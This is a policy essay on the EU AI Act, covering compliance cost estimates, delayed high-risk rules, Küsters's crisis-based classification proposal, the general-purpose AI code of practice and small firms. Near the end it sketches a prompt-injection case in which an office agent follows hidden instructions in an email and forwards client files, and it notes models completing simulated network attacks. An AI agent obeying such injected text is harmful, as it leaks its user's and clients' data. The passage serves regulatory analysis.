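Kullas and Harta titled their economic chapter "Ökonomische Folgenabschätzung" (economic impact assessment) but gave no figure for costs. In the memorandum to its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), the Commission estimated that meeting the requirements would add €6,000 to €7,000 to the cost of an average high-risk system priced at about €170,000. Verification would bring the added cost to between €9,000 and €14,500, or roughly 5% to 9% of the price. Users would spend another €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, the Commission's internal quality control body, rejected the first version of the Commission's impact assessment and approved a revised one in March 2021.

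The Commission had also paid for a background study by CEPS and the consultancies ICF and Wavestone. Its headline estimate of compliance costs was higher, at 17% of total AI investment costs, according to DataGuidance's *Study for European Commission estimates AI regulation compliance to cost 17%*. For a system costing €170,000, that is about €29,000.

Ben Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation made the largest estimates, in a study also published by the Washington think tank ITIF (2021). Tech Monitor reported that he put the annual compliance cost at more than €10 billion by 2025 and predicted that AI investment in Europe would fall by 20%. He counted about €3.4 trillion of economic activity as high-risk and estimated that a small business with one high-risk product could face costs of up to €400,000.

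Much of the dispute was about how many systems are high-risk. The Commission replied that Mueller had missed the key point, which was that the heavy duties apply only to high-risk applications. CEPS (2021), which had co-written the background study, objected that he had counted entire sectors as high-risk. In education, for example, the draft covers only systems that assess students or decide on admissions. If compliance adds 17% to all AI spending, it costs €17 for every €100 spent, but only €1.70 if the 17% applies just to the tenth of systems that the Commission expected to be high-risk. The main reason to doubt the largest estimates is therefore cep's argument that a closed list keeps costs down.

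The figure of one tenth was open to question. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, thought the draft defined high-risk systems too broadly for that figure to hold, and asked for a replacement assessment in *Request to review the Impact Assessment of the AI Act* (2022). Mueller also thought the debate depended on this share, according to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021).

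The other disagreement was about quality management systems, the written procedures by which a company designs, tests and monitors its products. Setting one up can cost hundreds of thousands of euros. Mueller included this cost, but Commission staff left it out because most companies that make AI systems already had one, and called its inclusion "misleading". A manufacturer of medical devices certainly has one, but a start-up that writes CV-screening software may not, and the Commission's figure is too low for a firm without one. CEPS nevertheless considered €400,000 too high for small firms.

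Nobody has measured what the high-risk duties cost, because they do not apply yet. The best recent evidence comes from the Commission's staff, who acknowledged in November 2025 that several compliance costs could be higher than the 2021 assessment had assumed, according to the Parliament's research service. The research service gives the original maximum as €10,000 per company, which is less than the sum of the upper ends of the Commission's ranges for compliance and verification.

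The Commission did not carry out a new impact assessment for its 2025 amendments, but it estimated that they would save up to €429.5 million a year in administrative costs. About half of the saving would have come from ending companies' duty to ensure that their staff understand AI, a duty that applies to all AI systems, not only high-risk ones. Parliament and the Council kept a milder version of that duty, so the saving will probably be smaller. Delaying the high-risk rules accounted for between €68 million and €204 million of the estimate.

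### Late standards and the postponement

cep had wanted standards to give the vague duties a definite meaning, and the final Act depends on them. A provider that follows a harmonised standard can presume that it meets the requirements the standard covers. The high-risk rules were due to apply to the listed uses from 2 August 2026, but the standards were not ready in time. Nor were many of the national authorities. The European Union acknowledged in the amending law that these delays had made compliance more burdensome than expected, and postponed the rules to 2 December 2027 for listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

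The Commission had proposed starting the rules earlier if standards or other aids became available, and on those two dates at the latest. SMEunited, an association of small businesses, also wanted the start tied to the standards. The lawmakers chose fixed dates, as the technology industry association CCIA Europe had requested. The duties will therefore begin on those dates even if the standards are not yet available. In that case, small firms would face the uncertainty that Kullas and Harta described, though with much lower maximum fines.

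The amendments also reduce paperwork for smaller firms. Small and medium-sized firms without partner or linked companies can now set up parts of the quality management system in a simpler way, which the earlier text allowed only for the very smallest firms. Small mid-caps can now use the simplified technical documentation form that the Act already offered to small and medium-sized firms. The amendments remove AI in machinery from the Act's high-risk regime, and the Commission must write equivalent requirements into machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028.

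Systems already on the market benefit most, because the high-risk duties apply to them only if their design changes significantly after the new dates. One lawful sale before then exempts every later copy of the same model. If the American company sells its CV tool to one private firm in November 2027 and leaves the design unchanged, it can keep selling the tool to others without meeting the high-risk requirements. For systems intended for public authorities, this exemption ends on 2 August 2030. Kullas and Harta wanted lighter rules for software that does not change after sale, but they did not suggest exempting it from the data and accuracy requirements.

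## Küsters on AI in crises, general-purpose models and small firms

### Why a crisis can break a model

Kullas and Harta accepted that lawmakers can sort AI systems by risk in advance. A year later, Küsters questioned this in his paper on AI and the polycrisis. He began with the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008. Central bankers had refined their economic models during a long calm period, but the models were little help once markets collapsed. Jean-Claude Trichet, then president of the European Central Bank, recalled feeling "abandoned by conventional tools". Küsters expected AI systems to fail for the same reason.

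A machine-learning model finds patterns in past cases and applies them to new ones, which works as long as the new cases resemble the old. Major financial crises happen about once every 25 years on average, so a model has few of them to learn from, and the data from a crisis usually have gaps. Some shocks have no precedent. Küsters borrowed the terms "black swans", for unforeseeable events with extreme consequences, and "grey rhinos", for slow, familiar dangers, such as household debt, that make a shock worse. In a polycrisis, several such events and dangers interact.

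Küsters acknowledged that people also misjudge new situations, but he worried more about AI because it is harder to inspect, the people it affects often cannot appeal, and its errors can spread quickly. For example, if fifty banks use a model that misinterprets a lockdown, all fifty could turn away customers on the same afternoon, whereas a bank clerk who makes the same mistake would turn away only a few customers.

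Küsters considered two technical remedies: collecting and sharing more data, and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error instead of from a fixed dataset. He thought both would help somewhat but that nobody could update the data fast enough to keep up with several crises at once. He concluded that nobody can know a system's overall risk, so a law based purely on risk levels might not be enough.

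That conclusion needs qualifying, because the Commission's list of high-risk uses depends largely on how much an error would hurt someone, and a wrongly refused loan does harm in normal times too. A crisis mainly makes errors more likely, but sometimes it also makes them more harmful. For example, a blocked online purchase is normally a nuisance, but during a lockdown it can leave someone without groceries.

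### His cases

The clearest case is card fraud detection. Fair Isaac Corp (FICO), an American company, sells software that detects suspicious card payments. At the start of the pandemic, the software was still based on people doing most of their shopping in person. When lockdowns moved shopping online, it flagged a large number of legitimate purchases and recommended refusing millions of them.

The credit scores of Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, are weaker evidence. Ant had kept defaults at about 1% with scores that used people's hobbies and purchases as well as their credit history. The scores worked less well early in the pandemic, and Küsters suggested that isolation had changed the habits they relied on. He also acknowledged that many borrowers were under financial stress. Defaults would therefore have risen even with an up-to-date model. He had no figures to separate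 the two causes.

Küsters used an American medical example, which involves no sudden shock, to show that a prediction can worsen the crisis it is meant to contain. Software estimates a patient's risk of opioid addiction, and researchers found that it often leads to vulnerable patients or those with complicated conditions being refused treatment.

Predictive policing adds a feedback loop. If the police send fewer patrols to a district, they record fewer crimes there, and the software then recommends even fewer patrols. Küsters added that such a district may become an easier target for terrorists, because the software has data on past charges but not on the district's railway station or power supplier. The claim about terrorists is plausible, but he gave no example of it happening.

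Only the FICO and Ant cases therefore show a shock making a model unreliable. The medical and police software can do harm with or without a shock, and the ordinary duties on data and human oversight address that harm more directly.

### His amendments

Küsters proposed to keep the Commission's risk levels but adapt them to crises, and to make more information about AI systems public:

- **Classification:** More systems would count as high-risk whenever the economic or political situation suggests that their training data no longer match reality. For instance, all limited-risk systems would have to meet the high-risk duties during a war, a pandemic or a loss of critical infrastructure.
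- **Exemptions:** The Council wanted to exempt systems whose output is only ancillary to a decision. Küsters would have exempted them only if the output is "entirely immaterial" to the decision and a significant risk is unlikely even during several simultaneous shocks.
- **Audits:** Companies would have to publish their AI audits. As one possible form of this, he suggested disclosing the critical findings for peer review.
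- **Registration:** The EU database would show where high-risk systems are in use, as well as which ones are on sale. The strictest transparency duties would fall on public authorities and dominant companies.

He also wanted more companies to have teams that check how their AI performs after launch. He cited a 2021 McKinsey survey of 1,843 firms, most of which did not run such checks regularly.

### Would a crisis switch work?

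The crisis-dependent classification is his most original idea, and his own cases are a good test of it. Under the 2021 proposal they would probably have fallen into these classes:

| Case | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Card-fraud detection | No new duties | It is not a listed use, and it doesn't talk to customers or read their emotions |
| Credit scores | High-risk | Checking creditworthiness is a listed use |
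| Opioid-risk software | High-risk | EU law would probably treat it as a medical device that needs an outside check |
| Software that assigns patrols to districts | No new duties | The listed police uses concern predictions about people, not places |

None of the four cases involves a limited-risk system, so moving such systems to a higher risk class during a crisis would not have changed any of them, including the millions of refused purchases. Küsters could have found better examples, such as software that learned to read emotions from uncovered faces, which will struggle when everyone wears a mask, or a health service's chatbot, which may keep giving last year's advice.

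Küsters offered the limited-risk class as only one way to do it. A broader version could also have covered fraud detection, but then any program the draft counts as AI could have become high-risk at short notice.

Küsters did not say who would declare a crisis. If the Commission declared one by delegated act, Parliament and the Council could take three months to consider an objection, while lockdowns began within days. Another model is the Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act of 2024, which lets the Council declare an emergency in the internal market. But nobody foresees a black swan, so any declaration would come after the models had started to fail. It is also unclear when the crisis would end. Küsters described the world as already in a polycrisis in 2022, and by that standard the stricter rules would have applied from the first day and might never have lapsed.

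If the EU declared a pandemic and a small company's chatbot became high-risk as a result, the company would need a risk management system, technical documentation and checks on its data, which take months. If it had to switch the chatbot off until then, the public would lose a service just when telephone lines were busiest. If it got a grace period, the duties would apply only after the worst was over. Retraining would not help at first either, because there would be little data about the new situation. Human oversight is the only high-risk duty that could help within days. For example, a bank could have its staff review refused purchases, or make its software less likely to block purchases.

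A careful provider would prepare for the high-risk duties before any crisis, so it would pay for them even in years without one. This would undo much of the benefit that Kullas and Harta saw in a closed list. A phrase like "economic or political climate" also gives companies much less guidance than the draft's criteria for adding uses to that list. Küsters presented his scheme as a demand of cep as a whole, so within a year cep had both praised a closed list and asked for one that opens in a crisis.

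The draft already had a more precise tool in Article 67, which let an authority order a company to fix or withdraw an AI system that complied with the law but still endangered people or other public interests. This would not have prevented the first wrongly refused purchases, but it required no declaration of a crisis and affected only the failing system.

Küsters wanted lawmakers to adopt simple, robust rules instead of adjusting them to each new crisis. Such rules would keep the economy working reasonably well in the next crisis, even if they made it somewhat less efficient in normal times. He also recognised that start-ups cannot hire lawyers and computer scientists as easily as large companies can, and he wanted rules that leave room for them. This is a good principle, but it is an argument against a classification that changes with the political climate.

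It fits his narrower exemption much better. In a benefits office, for example, software might suggest the order in which to handle claims while staff read every file. In a normal month, the software's output is ancillary. In a pandemic, claims multiply, staff only get through those at the top, and its ranking in effect determines who gets money in time. A provider can foresee this before selling the product, so nobody has to declare a crisis. The wording "entirely immaterial" goes too far, though, because nobody buys software whose output makes no difference.

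Publishing audits would also work in both quiet years and crises, and it could expose a model that has never faced unusual conditions. But a detailed report on a fraud detector's weaknesses would help fraudsters. Disclosing only the critical findings, and only to qualified reviewers, would reduce this problem.

### What the final Act took up

The final Act does not classify AI systems differently in a crisis, and in one respect its rules become looser. Under Article 46, an authority may allow a high-risk system onto the market before its conformity assessment is complete, for exceptional reasons such as public security or the protection of life and health. The 2021 draft had a similar rule. This exception makes sense if a hospital urgently needs a diagnostic tool, but it also allows less thoroughly checked software onto the market when Küsters expected software to be least reliable.

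The exemption for low-risk uses does not mention crises either. The final Act expressly excludes fraud detection from the high-risk entry on creditworthiness, so its treatment is now further from what Küsters wanted.

Küsters got more of what he wanted on registration. Public authorities must register their use of most listed high-risk systems, although police and migration authorities do so in a non-public part of the database. He can't be credited with this duty, because the Council had already added a similar one before he published his paper, in which he welcomed it. Dominant private companies have no such duty, and companies do not have to publish their audits.

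The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after sale and to make them as resilient as possible to errors in their surroundings. These duties are the part of the Act closest to Küsters's main concern. The Commission's draft already contained both, and he had considered its monitoring rules insufficient.

### From ChatGPT to the code of practice

OpenAI had released ChatGPT two weeks before the polycrisis paper appeared. In January 2023, Küsters (2023), in *ChatGPT erfordert mehr digitale Mündigkeit*, turned from systems that predict to systems that write. The title says that ChatGPT requires more digital maturity, by which he meant that people need to understand how such a tool works before they rely on it. He rejected both a ban and detailed regulation, and proposed a framework with five pillars:

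- **Transparency:** Developers should disclose their training data and the logic of their algorithms.
- **Competition:** No provider should control access to models that whole industries depend on. If one does, the EU should consider regulating it as a "gatekeeper", as it does the largest online platforms.
- **Access:** The EU could support a large European language model with public money.
- **Standards:** Developers should build in limits against hate speech, monitor for disinformation and block abusive users. People who publish a chatbot's text should document the prompts they used.
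- **Rights:** Lawmakers should settle open questions about copyright, privacy and personal data, such as whether authors of training texts deserve payment.

Küsters argued for a publicly funded language model, a surprising idea from a free-market think tank. He admitted that it might look radical, but said that Europe would otherwise depend on opaque foreign models whose built-in values outsiders could not check.

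He also welcomed plans to bring general-purpose AI under the AI Act. He argued that leaving it out would shift responsibility from the developers to the companies that use their models, which would be hard on European start-ups. The final Act largely follows this reasoning. It requires developers of general-purpose models to document them for the companies that build on them, publish a summary of the training content and have a copyright policy.

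The Act adds stricter duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a phrase that also appears in the title of Küsters's 2022 paper. He used it for failures that spread from one part of society to another, but in the Act it refers to the dangers of the most capable models. A model is presumed to belong to this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Developers can show that they meet their duties by following a voluntary code of practice, which independent experts drafted with comments from nearly 1,000 participants.

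Küsters joined the working group on risks and commented on the first draft in November 2024. In *Vers une gouvernance robuste de l'IA en Europe*, Küsters (2024) cited his polycrisis paper and asked for cascading effects to be added to the list of systemic risks. He also considered the computing threshold increasingly inadequate, because better methods can produce a powerful model with less computing, and suggested adding tests of what a model can do. In this more practical version of his 2022 argument, he wanted developers to study how a failure in one system sets off failures in others, instead of relying on a label that changes with the political situation.

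He was less concerned about "loss of control", where a provider can no longer control a powerful autonomous model. He called such scenarios speculative and suggested that a more balanced list might leave them out in favour of making models easier to explain. This is hard to reconcile with his earlier view that the worst shocks are the ones nobody has seen before. If the risk of such shocks justifies caution about credit scores, the lack of a precedent is a poor reason to leave loss of control off the list.

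In *Next Steps in Addressing Systemic AI Risk*, Küsters (2025) called the second draft of the code a significant improvement, but the third disappointed him. In *Feedback on the Third Draft of the GPAI CoP*, in March 2025, he warned that the code was turning into a description of what large American companies already did. He complained that the drafters had weakened the list of risks, external audits and whistleblower protection, and had replaced regular reassessments with occasional ones.

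The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, agreed about the risks and the whistleblowers. It saw progress on audits because the third draft made it harder than the second for companies to exempt themselves from an outside assessment. A contributor to Verfassungsblog (2025), a blog on constitutional law, objected by contrast that the AI Act does not provide for external evaluators.

The final code came out in July 2025. In its safety chapter, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, met several of Küsters's demands:

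- **Cascading effects:** The possibility that a risk sets off a chain reaction is one of the characteristics that help to identify it as systemic.
- **Loss of control:** It remains one of four risks that every signatory must assess.
- **External audits:** Outside evaluators must test a model unless it is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or the company cannot find a qualified evaluator.
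- **Whistleblowers:** The code counts a ban on retaliation, and yearly information for staff about their protection, among the signs of a healthy risk culture. Staff who report breaches of the Act are also protected by EU whistleblower law.
- **Reassessment:** Companies must generally update the safety report on their most capable models at least every six months.

The exception for similarly safe models partly supports Küsters's fear that the rules would favour dominant companies. To use it, a company needs detailed information about the older model, which usually only that model's developer has. A newcomer with no earlier model will therefore find it harder to avoid the outside test.

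### Small firms

In the same March 2025 comments, Küsters asked when a start-up that fine-tunes a model becomes liable as its provider. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, for instance on a law firm's contracts, to make it better at one task. Without a threshold, a start-up with ten employees might have to take on the duties of a company like OpenAI.

The drafters did not settle this in the code, and the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) left it to separate guidance. In that guidance, the Commission suggested in July 2025 that a company becomes the provider of a modified model if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used for the original. If the original took 3 × 10^25 operations, the start-up would have to use more than 10^25, far more than a small firm could normally afford. Even then, its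 duties would cover only the modification. Küsters had wanted a threshold, and this one protects nearly all small firms.

Küsters shows concern for small firms in all his papers, but his advice changed. In 2024 he asked whether the code should exempt them from some rules or help them follow the same rules as everyone else. He thought exemptions might be better for competitiveness, but noted that a small developer's model can also be dangerous. By September 2025, in the *Harvard Business Review* article *How SMEs Can Prepare for the EU’s AI Regulations*, Küsters and Waber (2025) were telling small firms that they could win customers through compliance.

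A week later, Küsters (2025) argued in a cep paper, *SMEs Worldwide Must Prepare Now for Europe’s New Ambitious AI Regulation*, that firms which examine their training data for bias will build more accurate products. That is plausible for a CV-screening tool that overlooks good applicants. But greater accuracy gives a firm a commercial advantage only if customers can tell which tool is better, and a small firm has to pay for the work before it sees any return. Küsters also wrote before lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules, so firms that followed his advice were ready sixteen months before the law required their competitors to be.

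### AI agents

In 2022 Küsters feared that AI would work badly in a crisis, but by June 2026 he was worried about attackers using it effectively. In *Shadow AI as a Business Risk*, he warned companies about employees who use AI without permission, mostly through private ChatGPT accounts and soon through personal agents. Agents are AI systems that can use other software to pursue a goal without a human approving each step.

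The German version, cep's *Schatten-KI als Geschäftsrisiko*, reports that AI models can now complete more than twenty steps of a simulated network attack on their own. Less than two years earlier, they could complete fewer than two. An attack costs about €75. According to the paper's list of sources (*Nachweise*), cep converted this figure from an estimate by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The concern from 2022 about failures that spread remains. One coordinated attack could hit so many companies at once that no single insurer could cover the damage.

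Küsters claimed that the AI Act covers agents in principle but is ineffective in practice. Model developers must address the risk of misuse, he argued, while companies that offer agents have only general cybersecurity duties. Suppose a small company builds an agent on another company's model, and an employee lets it read the office email. An attacker sends a message with hidden instructions, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user and forwards the client files. Reading email is not a listed high-risk use, so the Act's requirements on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity do not apply to the agent.

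His claim is too broad for other agents. An agent that ranks job applicants is high-risk, like any other CV-screening tool. Küsters himself advised companies to check which of their AI applications could be high-risk. A company that sells an agent built on its own very powerful model also has the duties of a model developer.

The gap is therefore widest for general-purpose assistants from companies that build on someone else's model. Unauthorised use widens it further, because the Act places duties on whoever uses a system "under its authority", and an employer can hardly supervise an employee's private agent or keep its logs without knowing about it.
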